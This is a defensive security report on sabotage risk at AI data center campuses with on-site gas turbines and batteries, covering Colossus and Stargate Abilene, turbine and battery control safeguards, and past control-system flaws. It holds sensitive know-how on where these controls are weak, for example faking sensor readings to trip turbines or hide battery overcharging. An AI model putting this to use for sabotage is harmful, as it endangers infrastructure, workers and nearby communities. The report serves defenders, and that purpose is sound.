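# How On-Site Gas Turbines and Batteries Change the Sabotage Risk at AI Data Centers

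## On-site power at AI campuses and the grid-only alternative

An AI data center campus is a group of buildings that house computers for training and running AI models, along with their cooling and electrical equipment. The largest campuses draw about a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 megawatts), roughly the demand of several hundred thousand homes. Most data centers buy their electricity from a utility, but since 2024 a number of AI developers have put their own power plants next to the computers, usually gas turbines and often large batteries as well. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, meaning generation or storage on the customer's side of the utility meter that serves the site directly.

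An on-site power plant adds operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, which a saboteur could try to misuse. This enlarges the campus's control surface, meaning every point at which a command, setting, software update or false measurement can change what the power equipment does. The plant also gives the campus a second source of electricity, which helps if someone attacks the first. Whether that benefit outweighs the added risk depends a lot on what equipment the site has and whether it runs all the time or is kept in reserve.

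### Why developers build their own plants

AI companies generate power on site mainly because it is faster than waiting for a grid connection, which usually takes five years or more in some American grid regions. When Elon Musk's company xAI (part of SpaceX since early 2026 and now called SpaceXAI) planned its first large data center in Memphis, utilities estimated that grid power would take years. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that xAI brought in mobile gas generators and had its first computers running four months later.

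Delays in opening an AI data center are expensive. Gaffney, in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, cites an estimate that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 1 GW campus that opens two years early earns an extra $20 billion or more. For comparison, SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy a batch of mobile turbines for about $2 billion. Developers will put up with permit fights and a mixed fleet of rented machines to get that revenue sooner.

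The rush to install power also affects security assessments. Trailer-mounted turbines come from several makers and may be removed within a year, so a site's equipment list goes out of date in months.

### The main equipment

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas spins a shaft that turns a generator, producing alternating current. Most of the turbines at the campuses described below are simple-cycle, meaning they do not reuse their exhaust heat, and many are aeroderivative, meaning they are adapted from jet engines. They are small for power-station turbines, at about 15 to 50 megawatts (MW) each, so a gigawatt takes dozens of them.

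Switchgear connects the generators to the campus. It consists mainly of circuit breakers and protection relays, which open the breakers when electrical conditions become unsafe. Transformers raise or lower the voltage between parts of the system.

Large batteries come in steel containers full of lithium-ion cells. The Memphis sites use Tesla's version, the Megapack. A battery management system (BMS) measures and protects the cells, modules and racks, and an inverter converts between the direct current in the cells and the alternating current outside. A battery is rated by its power in megawatts and by the energy it holds in megawatt-hours (MWh). Reports often give only one of these ratings, but two batteries with the same energy can differ in power by a factor of two.

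The site controller coordinates the batteries with the generators, the loads and the grid. At some sites, it also manages islanding (running on the site's own generation and storage while disconnected from the grid) and synchronizing (matching voltage, frequency and phase before joining two live electrical systems). AI computers make coordination harder than usual because of load swings (rapid rises and falls in the power they draw).

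How much a site controller has to do depends on the site's relation to the grid. COMPASS (2026), a research consortium at the University of Texas, distinguishes between grid-only supply, hybrid supply (grid plus on-site plant under a central controller), microgrids with a local controller, sites that keep the grid as a backup, and isolated systems. A campus can change categories as its grid connection grows, and both campuses profiled below have done so or plan to.

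### What a grid-only campus already has

A grid-only campus here means one that takes its power from the utility and has ordinary standby batteries and diesel generators, but no large power plant of its own. It is the right baseline for judging what on-site power changes, and it already contains a fair amount of operational technology (OT).

Electricity arrives at high voltage at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage and protection relays guard the lines and transformers. If the utility supply fails, uninterruptible power supplies (cabinets of batteries and power electronics near the computers) carry the load for a few minutes. In that time, controllers start the diesel generators, and transfer switches move the load from the utility feed to the generators. When utility power returns, the switches move the load back. The relays, battery cabinets, generators and transfer switches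 all have their own controls, typically with adjustable settings and firmware, and operators commonly connect them to a monitoring network. Some also have a remote connection to their manufacturer.

Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation of Texas air permits, found at least 38 data centers that had received quick permits for on-site power sources since 2024. Together they had more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, or about 55 per site. Anyone who kept a site's generators from starting could turn an ordinary grid outage into a shutdown, even at a campus with no turbines. The utility also has control systems, which the campus owner can't inspect or repair.

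A grid-only campus therefore still has some sabotage risk. But its standby equipment is idle for most of the year, and a hidden fault in a diesel controller does harm only if the utility supply also fails. A fault in a plant that is carrying the load affects the computers immediately unless another source takes over. Whether a turbine is "primary" or "backup" therefore comes up often in the rest of this report.

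### What a large on-site plant adds

Compared with that baseline, a campus with its own large plant typically has:

- Turbine and generator controls, a set for each unit, plus the equipment that delivers gas at the right pressure. Where the plant is the primary supply, these run around the clock.
- Batteries big enough to exchange power with the whole campus, and sometimes with the grid. The standby batteries of a grid-only site bridge a few minutes for the computers behind them.
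- A site controller with authority over many units at once. Standby generators often have a shared controller as well, but it spends most of its life waiting.
- Breakers and controls for islanding and synchronizing at the scale of the whole site. A grid-only campus does something similar, on a smaller scale, at its transfer switches.
- More vendor links, the data connections through which a manufacturer or service firm monitors, updates or adjusts equipment.
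- Dependence on a gas supply, unless the turbines can also burn a stored fuel.

A battery can protect the campus by holding up the voltage while a turbine trips, and turbines can power it through a grid outage that outlasts its diesel. But counting the machines overstates the protection, because one fault or attack can disable several units that should have backed each other up. Forty turbines of the same model, running the same version of the control software, are exposed to this kind of common-cause failure.

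### Colossus 1 and 2

SpaceXAI's Memphis campuses are the best-documented case of a developer building generation first and seeking grid power later. Colossus 1, the older and smaller campus, started up in September 2024 on gas generators alone. By May 1, 2025, it had a substation supplying 150 MW from the grid, along with 150 MW of Megapacks, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The chamber expected a second substation that fall, after which the remaining turbines would serve as backup. Aerial photographs had shown 35 turbines at the peak. Cleanview found 12 in satellite imagery from May 2026, all Solar SMT-130 units of about 16.5 MW, or roughly 198 MW in total.

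It is unclear whether those 12 turbines are really in reserve. Cleanview infers from the finished substation that the site now gets 300 MW from the grid. But the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was supplying less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and 2 combined in August 2026, according to a Memphis Commercial Appeal report summarized in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site's computers need 340 MW before cooling. If the utility figure is right and the computers are running near full load, the turbines must be in regular use. The two grid figures may also describe different things, since a substation that can carry 300 MW may deliver only half of that to the customer.

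Colossus 2 is much bigger, with 946 MW of computing equipment in June 2026 and a projected 1,531 MW in early 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The first buildings are in Memphis, and the turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, at a former Duke Energy power station. Medium-voltage lines carry power from the turbines to the buildings, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis's profile of the site.

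Mississippi let the company run trailer-mounted turbines for up to a year without air permits, and the fleet grew quickly. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees energy, wrote to Musk in July that a plan for 16 turbines had become at least 60. By mid-July the number was 69. Later that month the state and MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that operates the plant, settled on a removal schedule in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026). MZX may add no more temporary units, and each existing one has a final date:

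| Temporary turbines at Southaven | Units | Nameplate capacity | Must stop by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE TM2500 | 11 | 290 MW | August 18–28, 2026 |
| GE TM2500 | 2 | 55 MW | December 17, 2026 |
| Solar SMT-130 | 14 | 231 MW | December 31, 2026 |
| GE TM2500 (21) and Mitsubishi FT8 (21) | 42 | 1,200 MW | March 23 to July 14, 2027 |

The whole fleet had a nameplate capacity of 1,776 MW and an expected output of about 1,700 MW in local conditions. Under this schedule, at most 58 of the temporary units, totaling 1,486 MW, could still be running in early December 2026. The schedule gives only the latest retirement dates, so MZX may have retired some machines sooner.

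Mississippi permitted the replacements in March 2026. They are 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW: 17 Solar Titan 130s, 16 larger Solar Titan 350s and 8 ProEnergy PE6000s of about 50 MW each. Supply problems delayed some of them, and none was in place in May. By November 3 the plant was using eight converted jet engines with state permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. These are probably the first of the permanent fleet, since their number matches the eight ProEnergy units. Musk has also confirmed an order for five much larger turbines, totaling 1,900 MW, from the Korean manufacturer Doosan.

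The battery totals are less certain, because neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI has confirmed one for Colossus 2, and the counts for Colossus 1 disagree. Cleanview counted 119 Megapacks at Colossus 1 in its satellite imagery and rated them at about 120 MW. The timeline in the same profile lists 168 Megapacks, rated at 324 MW, in May 2025, but gives no source. The ratings work out to about 1 MW per Megapack for the first count and almost 2 MW for the second, so they don't help show which count is right. The count of 119 is better supported for 2026. Both counts could be correct if some Megapacks were removed after May 2025.

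Battery counts for Colossus 2 differ mostly because they were made on different dates. Canary Media's staff counted 720 Megapacks in a satellite image for *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) dates that image to July 11. A later SemiAnalysis count reached 1,377. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *Elon Is Doing It Again* on November 3 that 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage was "already being installed", with more to come. Spread across 1,377 Megapacks, that is about 4.3 MWh each, a plausible size, so the two SemiAnalysis figures are consistent.

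The turbines at Southaven provide a rough check on counts made from satellite imagery. Cleanview estimated 59 from images taken in mid-May 2026, and the dates in the state's inventory put 58 there on May 13. However, an image cannot show whether a battery container has a working connection, and the phrase "being installed" does not specify how much of the 5.9 gigawatt-hours was in service.

The grid connection is the newest change. In May 2026, according to Cleanview, Colossus 2 had no utility power, and xAI said in response to a request for an injunction that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. On August 20 the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, approved a load of more than 100 MW for MZX Tech. SpaceXAI is to build the lines and transformers. On November 29 Musk posted that Colossus 2 was being connected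 to TVA at 500 kilovolts and that the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA had not published its own figure when Voltgrid News covered the post that day, and Musk did not say whether power was flowing yet.

If the grid link does deliver close to a gigawatt, Colossus 2 will change from an isolated power system to a hybrid one, and its owner will have to decide what to do with the turbines. According to SemiAnalysis, an owner with grid power can sell the plant's electricity to the grid, keep the plant as the primary supply, hold it as backup, or move the turbines elsewhere. Each option leaves the campus with a different exposure to sabotage.

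### Stargate Abilene

The developer Crusoe is building a campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI and Oracle. The plans included a large grid connection from early on. Crusoe (2025) announced eight buildings with 1.2 GW of total capacity and a 1.2 GW link to the grid that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates across most of the state. The first 200 MW of the campus began operating in September 2025.

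Crusoe also built a gas plant. In early 2025, the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics reported on an application for ten simple-cycle turbines, totaling 360.5 MW, to power only the site. Five are GE Vernova LM2500s of 34.1 MW each, and the other five are Solar Titan 350s. Satellite images show that construction ended in January 2026, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. The campus also has permits for 62 diesel generators, the usual source of standby power at data centers.

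Accounts of the turbines' purpose conflict. Crusoe called them backup in March 2025 and later told Floodlight that they would serve only as backup. The permit application gave their purpose as "primary and backup power", and the permits allow continuous use. Global Energy Monitor's public database entry, *Longhorn Data Center power station*, classes the 360.5 MW plant as operating and not as emergency or backup equipment. Cleanview suggests that the turbines may power the computers at first and become backup once the full grid connection is live, which would fit both descriptions.

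There is little direct evidence of how the plant runs. Floodlight's thermal camera caught one of the ten turbines operating in late March 2026, which could equally be a test or light regular use. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* describes a request to let the five GE turbines burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year each. A second fuel would help a backup plant that has to start when gas is short, but it would also help a primary plant. Records of running hours would settle the question. Without them, an assessor should probably assume the plant can carry load on any given day, because the permits allow it and the operator's intentions can change.

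The battery at Abilene appears to be only planned so far. According to the 2025 announcement, Lancium, the energy company that owns the underlying campus, planned large-scale battery storage and solar power there. Cleanview's later equipment list for the site includes turbines but no battery. Because the list covers generation equipment, this is only weak evidence that the site has no battery, but there is no firm evidence that one has been installed.

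Crusoe has applied to add 41 turbines and 18 generators to the site, and Global Energy Monitor lists 1,398 MW of new gas capacity there at the pre-construction stage, with a planned start in 2027. Crusoe is also developing a separate 900 MW campus next door for Microsoft, with two buildings, a 900 MW gas plant and a battery system (Crusoe, 2026). It is unclear how far that plant overlaps with the 41 turbines. Crusoe was still preparing the land in March 2026 and expects to power up the first building in mid-2027. Together, the two campuses would reach about 2.1 GW.

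### How common such plants have become

Plants on this scale were a novelty in 2024, and most of the capacity announced since then has not been built. Texas has the most planned projects. Floodlight cites a Cleanview tally of at least 15 gas plants tied to data centers there, and a Global Energy Monitor researcher's finding that the state has more than 80 GW of new gas plants in its construction pipeline, about half of it for data centers. E&E News' *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play* reports that state regulators have approved 93 turbines totaling more than 5 GW for a single campus near Amarillo. Regulators have also approved a 7.65 GW application from another developer, Pacifico Energy. SemiAnalysis forecasts that data centers with behind-the-meter power will pass 40 GW by 2028. The Texas pipeline for data centers alone is about that size, so many of its projects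 will probably arrive after 2028 or not at all. Even a fraction of them would make on-site generation common at large AI campuses.

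## Gas turbine controls and what each one can affect

A gas turbine has operating controls that run it and protective controls that shut it down before a fault can damage it. Someone who interferes with the operating controls can often stop the turbine, but damaging it is harder because the protective controls would normally shut it down first.

Two control systems run many of the turbines in the sizes that AI campuses buy. One is the Mark VIe, made by GE Vernova, General Electric's former energy business. The company's *Why upgrade to MarkVIe?* describes it as the standard platform for all its new units. The other is Turbotronic, made by Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary. The company's *Safety and Sustainability* lists version 6 as current, but its *Titan 250 Turbomachinery Package Specification* (2008), which covers the older version 4, gives the most detailed public description.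 Other gas turbines go through similar steps, though the details vary by model and owner.

### From the start command to full load

To start the Titan 250, the controller first tests the lubricating oil pump and fuel valves and checks the gas pressure. An electric starter motor then turns the shaft, and the moving air flushes out any leftover gas. The controller admits a little fuel and lights it only after this flush. If this sequence fails, the turbine usually doesn't start. That matters little at a plant that is already running, but it would prevent a backup plant from supplying power when needed.

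After ignition, the controller opens the fuel valve gradually, and the engine speeds up until it no longer needs the starter. The controller then adjusts the fuel to hold the shaft at the right speed and caps the power according to temperature and speed. The fuel control valves close if they lose their command signal or power, and two separate shutoff valves close if they lose the compressed air that operates them, so any of these losses stops the unit safely. Wrong commands are a greater concern, because too much fuel can overheat the turbine blades or drive the shaft too fast.

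Combustion control keeps the flame stable. Solar's low-emission combustor mixes the fuel with extra air before burning it, which limits nitrogen oxides (NOx), and the controller divides the fuel between main and pilot injectors. If the mixture is too lean, the flame can go out and the unit trips (shuts down automatically). An unstable flame can cause pressure pulses that crack combustor parts over time. Temperature probes around the turbine detect some of these problems. On the Titan 250, the controller raises an alarm if one probe's reading differs too much from the average and shuts the unit down if two do. Some manufacturers can adjust combustion remotely.

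The generator's own controls include a voltage regulator, which adjusts the generator's magnetic field to keep the output voltage steady, and a synchronizer, which matches the generator to any live system before the breaker closes. Closing the breaker out of step can damage the machine. In the Titan 250, one module does both jobs, shares load with other generators and performs several protection functions, so a single bad module could cause a voltage problem and fail to react to it. Solar Turbines cautions that this built-in protection typically falls short of what utilities require for their distribution systems, which need certified relays with settings based on a study of the whole system. Separate protection relays are the independent safeguard, but they disconnect healthy generators if their settings are too sensitive. If the settings are too loose, a short circuit can burn out equipment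 before the breaker opens.

In a normal stop, the controller opens the breaker, lets the engine idle until it cools, and then closes the fuel valves. In an emergency stop, it opens the breaker and closes the fuel valves at once, skipping the idle. In both cases, a motor keeps the hot rotor turning slowly so that it doesn't bend, while oil keeps flowing through the bearings. A safe stop therefore depends on equipment that must keep working after the turbine stops producing power. The Titan 250 has battery-powered backups for the turning motor and the oil pump.

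### Overspeed trips and backup shutdown systems

A generator that suddenly loses its load speeds up within seconds, and a rotor that spins too fast can break apart. Turbines therefore have an overspeed trip that can stop them independently of the normal speed control. Emerson's *Electronic Turbine Overspeed Protection* describes a design with three speed detectors that trips the turbine when at least two detect overspeed, so one broken detector can't cause a false trip or prevent a necessary one.

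GE takes the separation further. According to GE's *Tripping Reliability*, a chapter of its Mark VIe redundancy guide, the backup protection has its own power supplies, processors and input and output circuits. Its hardware and software differ from the main controller's, so one design flaw is less likely to disable both. It typically covers overspeed, the manual emergency trip and a check on synchronizing. For heavy-duty turbines, GE's *Mark VIe Controls System Redundancy Options* describes a standard arrangement of two triple-redundant overspeed systems that can each trip the other, while the industry standard API 670 specifies one. Most turbines at AI campuses are smaller, so owners should check what protection each unit has.

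Redundancy protects less well against sabotage than against breakdowns. According to GE, each controller in a triple-redundant Mark VIe compares three readings and uses the middle one. This handles a failed sensor or processor well, but it does little against a bad program loaded into all three controllers.

The Titan 250's backup shutdown system has a similar limit. If it detects that the main processor has failed, it opens the breaker, closes the fuel valves and keeps oil flowing to the bearings. A processor that is running normally on altered instructions might not trigger it. The emergency stop buttons connect to both the main and backup systems, so an operator who notices the problem can still stop the unit. For current machines, Solar offers a backup safety controller with an isolated second channel to customers whose project or insurer requires it, which suggests that many units don't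 have one.

It also matters who can change a safeguard's limits. Emerson's speed detectors work independently of the speed controller, but the controller can configure their set points and run tests on them. The Titan 250's vibration monitor gets its configuration from the main control processor. Older turbines often have a mechanical overspeed trip, which has no software to alter. EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund, has guidance on replacing mechanical trips with digital ones, including on gas turbines. Digital trips need less maintenance and reduce the danger of serious damage during tests, but an owner who makes the change should also restrict access to the new settings.

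All these protections work by stopping the machine, so a false alarm also shuts off its power. GE gives the example of two trip valves, either of which can stop the turbine. Adding the second valve makes the turbine more likely to stop when it should, but also more likely to stop when it doesn't need to. In the same guide, GE attributes over half of forced outages to sensors, actuators and wiring. A saboteur who only wants an outage might not have to defeat the safeguards, since triggering them with a false reading could be enough.

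### Fuel, oil, cooling and emissions equipment

Losing lubrication can damage a turbine faster than losing any other supporting system, because the bearings carry a heavy rotor on a thin film of oil. The Titan 250 has three oil pumps: one driven by the turbine, one powered by alternating current and one powered by a battery. The battery-powered pump can run even when the control system has failed.

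A gas supply fault is less dangerous to the machine but can affect the whole plant. The Titan 250 needs gas at roughly 325 to 500 pounds per square inch, and its controller keeps it from running if the pressure is too high or too low. If the pipeline pressure is below that range, the site needs compressors, which have their own controllers. If those compressors run on electricity from the turbines they feed, a brief power failure can also cut off the fuel.

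Coolers keep the oil and the generator within their temperature limits. Some turbines cool the incoming air to get more power on hot days, and losing that equipment only reduces output. Emissions equipment rarely affects the turbine's safety, but a failure can cause the plant to violate its air permit. Some turbines inject water to reduce NOx. In Emerson's *Ovation GE LM6000 Gas Turbine Control System Retrofit*, the controller sets the water flow from a measurement of the gas flow, so a bad gas reading would also affect emissions.

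The table gives engineering judgments, based on these designs, of the likely consequences for a typical unit. The safeguards help only if they are installed and working.

| Control or system | Likely result of losing it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and speed control | Safe stop; wrong commands risk lasting damage | Overspeed and temperature trips, separate fuel shutoff valves |
| Combustion control | Safe stop if the flame goes out; gradual damage if it is unstable | Temperature probes and, on some units, pressure sensors |
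| Generator voltage control | Safe stop; damage possible if the voltage goes far out of range | Separate protection relays |
| Start and stop sequencing | No start, or a safe stop; damage possible if the rotor cools without turning | Backup shutdown system, battery-powered turning motor |
| Vibration and temperature monitoring | Alarm or safe stop; damage possible if false readings hide a fault | Separate sensors, physical inspection |
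| Overspeed trip | No immediate effect, but a later loss of load could destroy the rotor | Second overspeed system, regular testing |
| Protection relays | Safe disconnection if they trip wrongly; damage if they fail to trip | Backup relays elsewhere in the switchgear |
| Gas supply and compression | Safe stop of every unit on the same supply | Stored second fuel; batteries for a short time |
| Lubrication | Safe stop if a backup pump works; bearing damage if none does | Battery-powered pump |
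| Cooling | Reduced output or a safe stop | Temperature trips |
| Emissions equipment | Reduced output or a stop to comply with the permit | Separate emissions monitoring |

### What many small units change

A plant with dozens of small turbines loses little of its capacity when one stops. Solar Turbines' *Titan 130* lists the turbine's output as 16.53 MW, so a plant needs 61 of them to supply a gigawatt. With 66 installed, it could lose any five and still meet that load. A plant with five 380 MW turbines would lose a fifth of its capacity if one stopped.

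Small units also protect very well against unrelated breakdowns. If each of the 66 turbines is out of service 3% of the time (an assumed figure) and the outages are independent, ten or more would be out together for only about 15 minutes a year. But this calculation doesn't apply to a common-cause failure, which could stop all 66 at once.

Identical controllers are one such shared cause. Owners like them because staff learn one system and keep one set of spare parts. But a shared flaw can extend beyond the turbine controls. In December 2018, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *GE Mark VIe, EX2100e, EX2100e_Reg, and LS2100e*, an advisory on a flaw that could lead to unauthorized access to the controller. According to GE Power's *Mark VIe Web Server Update* (2018), the flaw affected GE's voltage and starter controls as well as the turbine controller, so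 the three were not separate layers of protection against it.

The fuel supply is another shared point of failure. Turbines from different makers may all draw on one pipeline, one pressure-regulating station or one set of compressors, and a pressure fault there would stop them all at once, though safely. Batteries can power the campus for a while, and turbines that can burn stored diesel can run for longer, provided the fuel-switching controls work and the tanks are full. A compressed-air system that serves several turbines' shutoff valves deserves the same scrutiny.

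A shared plant controller can send instructions to many turbines at once. GE Vernova's *A control system that adapts as your operations evolve* advertises a single environment for turbine, generator, voltage and supporting-equipment controls. This makes the plant easier to run and faults easier to trace. According to GE Vernova's *OEM expertise*, it also removes the need for most hardwired signals between the turbine controls and the plant's control system. Using fewer wires lowers the cost but makes more of the plant depend on the network. Limits inside each turbine's own controller can contain the effects of a bad plant-wide command, as long as the plant controller cannot change those limits.

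Restarting a whole plant also takes longer than restarting one unit. After a backup shutdown on the Titan 250, someone has to clear the faults and restore operation manually from the control panel, and the starter motor needs alternating current from another source. With dozens of turbines down and no grid connection, staff would have to use batteries or diesel generators to start the first few turbines, then start the rest.

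### Mixed and temporary fleets

Using turbines from several makers reduces the chance that one software flaw stops them all. The reduction may be smaller than the number of makers suggests, because different makers can buy parts from the same suppliers. For example, Solar built Turbotronic 4 on Rockwell Automation controllers, which are common throughout industry. The turbines may also share a gas supply and a plant controller.

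Mixed fleets are also harder to inventory. The name on a turbine doesn't identify its controls, because another company may have replaced them. Emerson's *GE Gas Turbine Control System* reports replacement systems on hundreds of GE turbines. GE Vernova sells Mark VIe modules that fit into its older Mark IV, Mark V and Mark VI systems, so one unit may contain two generations of equipment. Two turbines of the same model can also differ in ways the standard manual doesn't cover. The build sheet for one Titan 130, Solar Turbines' *Titan T 130 PowerPlant Scope Of Supply* (2019), includes a custom network connection to the panel that sheds load and a custom signal for the position of a fuel valve.

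Older controls also need more checking. In the 2008 specification, the full operator display for Turbotronic 4 ran on Windows 2000, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2010. Owners may have upgraded these machines since, but somebody has to check each one. A rental fleet that changes every few months needs this check repeatedly, as well as the right spare parts and technicians for each type of control. A mixed fleet is probably safer than a uniform one only if the owner knows what is in it and can maintain it.

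### Published flaws and attacks

Official advisories show that turbine controllers have had serious flaws, but not that anyone has used those flaws to damage a turbine. ICS-CERT's 2019 advisory, *GE Mark VIe Controller*, covered two weaknesses in the controller's login protections that could let an attacker issue commands within the control system. Every version had at least one of them. The advisory listed no known public attack code and described the flaws as not exploitable remotely, so the main concern is access to the site's control network. GE told owners to disable an outdated login service and reset the passwords when a controller enters service. Its engineers normally change the default settings during installation, but the owner of a used or relocated turbine should confirm that this happened. GE Vernova's *Mark VIe Certification* describes protections that let the controller install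 and run only authenticated code.

The clearest official account of malware in a turbine control system is from 2012. ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, reported that a contractor had unknowingly brought a virus into a power plant on a USB drive while installing software updates. The virus, a variant of the common Mariposa malware, infected about ten computers on the control network and delayed the plant's restart by about three weeks. The account gives no sign that anyone was targeting the plant or that the turbine was damaged. At another power plant, ICS-CERT found sophisticated malware on two engineering workstations that were vital to operations and had no backups.

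A more recent case was probably deliberate, but much less is public about it. In July 2026 a cyberattack took a British power plant offline for four days, according to Telegraph sources cited in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). The newspaper's sources also linked the attack to Iran. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it. Neither the type of plant nor the method is public, so the incident can't show that an attacker took over a gas turbine's controls, but it does suggest that small plants can be targets. *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (Townsend, 2026) raises the concern that attackers could repeat it at Britain's many other small generators.

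None of these accounts includes physical damage, and there seems to be no well-documented public case of a cyberattack wrecking a gas turbine in commercial service. The public record may be incomplete, because plant owners have reasons to keep such events quiet. But the lack of known cases fits how turbines work, since an attacker has to get past several safeguards to destroy one and may only need to trigger those safeguards to stop it. An outage of days or weeks is therefore the better-supported scenario. Lasting damage is less likely, but a campus that relies on its turbines should still plan for it, because replacing a large turbine can take far longer than restoring its computers.

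## Battery controls, fire safety and suppliers

Closing a gas turbine's fuel valves cuts off its energy source within seconds, but a battery has no equivalent shutoff. Even after its breakers open and the current stops, the charged cells keep their energy and can still burn. Battery protection therefore has to keep the cells within safe limits during operation and prevent one failed cell from setting fire to the rest.

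### From the cells to the site controller

A lithium-ion cell that overheats, is overcharged or has an internal defect can go into thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction that releases flammable gas. The heat can then spread through the module, the box that holds a group of cells. Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024), a study for the US Department of Energy, notes that cells contain no digital parts, so an attacker can't send one a command. A saboteur would have to act in the factory, get physical access to the cells, or use the electronics that control charging and discharging.

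The battery management system (BMS) uses sensor readings of voltage, current and temperature to estimate how full the battery is, even out differences between cells and disconnect any rack that leaves its safe range. In large batteries, Levels 1 and 2 of the BMS manage cells, modules and racks, while Level 3 coordinates many racks. *Securing Battery Energy Storage Systems from Cyberthreats* (Fox-Penner, Tonkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the BMS as the deepest point in the system that anyone can reach remotely. The cell manufacturer often supplies the BMS.

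The power converter connects the cells to the rest of the campus. It contains the inverter and has its own controls and protection, and it sets how fast the battery charges or discharges. Some batteries use one central inverter for many racks, and others have a smaller inverter near each group of modules. Using many smaller inverters involves the same trade-off as using a fleet of small, identical turbines.

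Cooling equipment keeps the cells and electronics within their temperature limits. During extreme heat in the western United States, several grid batteries shut down or lost capacity, mainly because they couldn't shed heat fast enough. Idaho National Laboratory also blames poor commissioning, wrongly coded inverters and bad data. A weakness in cooling or configuration can evidently disable several batteries at once, even without an attack.

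Smoke and gas detectors, ventilation and fire suppression are backups in case the other protections fail, but they can also cause damage. In September 2021, low levels of smoke armed the water-based suppression system at Vistra's battery in Moss Landing, California. Faulty couplings on hoses and pipes then sprayed water onto battery racks. Vistra reported limited damage.

The site controller and its energy management software send the commands to charge and discharge. They may be responding to requests from the owner, the grid operator or a program that looks for the best electricity price. At an AI campus, the controller may also use the battery to absorb load swings. The controller can command every container, so a bad instruction from it can affect far more capacity than a fault in one rack's BMS.

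### Safety electronics and operational electronics

In *Cybersecurity Considerations for Battery Energy Storage Systems*, a July briefing from Sandia National Laboratories, O'Brien (2026) divides a battery's electronics into two groups by the harm they could do if compromised. Compromised safety electronics could cause injury, death or equipment damage, while compromised operational electronics could take the battery offline but would not create a safety risk. O'Brien credits the division to a March 2026 presentation to NAATBatt, a battery trade association.

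Idaho National Laboratory assessed much the same equipment but asked whether each part can do its job in isolation. The table compares the two assessments.

| Part of the battery system | Group, according to O'Brien | Can it work in isolation, according to Idaho National Laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| BMS for cells, modules and racks (Levels 1 and 2) | Safety | Yes |
| Fire safety system | Safety | Yes |
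| BMS that coordinates many racks (Level 3) | Operational | Not rated separately from the rest of the BMS |
| Power converter | Not listed | No |
| Site controller and energy management software | Operational | No |

This mostly helps defenders, because the electronics that could let a fire start have the least need for an outside connection. An owner can restrict access to the rack-level BMS and the fire system without losing the use of the battery.

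The power converter is harder to deal with because it has to take instructions from higher-level systems to know when to charge. Idaho National Laboratory ranks it among the most critical parts because a compromised converter could affect both the flow of power and the charge protections in the BMS. An assessor should therefore probably treat it as safety equipment until someone shows that the BMS can overrule it.

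The label "operational" also depends on how the site is built. The briefing applies it to the site controller, which does much the same job as the energy management software. But in one of O'Brien's hypothetical scenarios, someone tampers with an update to that software and removes its safety limits, with possible consequences including overcharging and fire. Both can be right only if the rack-level BMS enforces its own limits and the site controller can't change them. If the limits exist only in the energy management software, that software is safety equipment.

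A battery going offline can also be serious at an AI campus. If the campus needs the battery to keep its turbines stable, losing it could shut down the computers as well. When a grid battery disconnects, its owner loses revenue, but the grid usually keeps running.

### False readings, bad updates and independent cutoffs

Most battery protections depend on accurate measurements. If a cell's reported voltage is lower than its real voltage, the BMS may keep charging the cell when it is already full, while the operator's screen looks normal. A false temperature reading can hide overheating in the same way. The BMS usually estimates the battery's state of charge less directly, by adding up the current that flows in and out. In another of O'Brien's scenarios, a hidden software bug corrupts this count long after installation, when the battery has already passed its acceptance tests.

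A faulty software update can affect more equipment than a faulty sensor. Vendors commonly send the same software to many units, so one bad update can become a common-cause failure across all the containers.

All six attack scenarios in the briefing are hypothetical. O'Brien pairs each with a real incident, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges, the tampered SolarWinds software updates or shootings at electrical substations, but none of the incidents was an attack on a large battery. They show that the general methods exist, but not how likely anyone is to use them on a battery or whether the battery's other protections would hold.

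Accident records provide some indirect support for this concern. Catastrophic battery failures have become less common, and Idaho National Laboratory attributes most of the remaining fires to faults in controls, battery management and power conversion, not to the cell material. If accidental faults in this equipment can cause a fire, deliberate interference with it plausibly could too.

Whether it would depends largely on the cutoffs that don't rely on the compromised system. A well-protected battery should have several:

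- Fuses and circuit breakers interrupt a dangerously high current. They may not react to slow overcharging, which can happen at a normal current.
- A voltage limit in the power converter, with its own sensor, can stop charging when a whole string of cells gets too full. It won't necessarily notice one bad cell among hundreds.
- Independent temperature sensors can disconnect a rack that overheats, whatever the BMS reports.
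- Gas detection and emergency ventilation reduce the risk of an explosion after a cell has failed.
- An emergency stop wired directly to the breakers lets staff disconnect the battery without using the control network.
- Insulation between modules and space between containers slow the spread of heat, and no software can switch them off.

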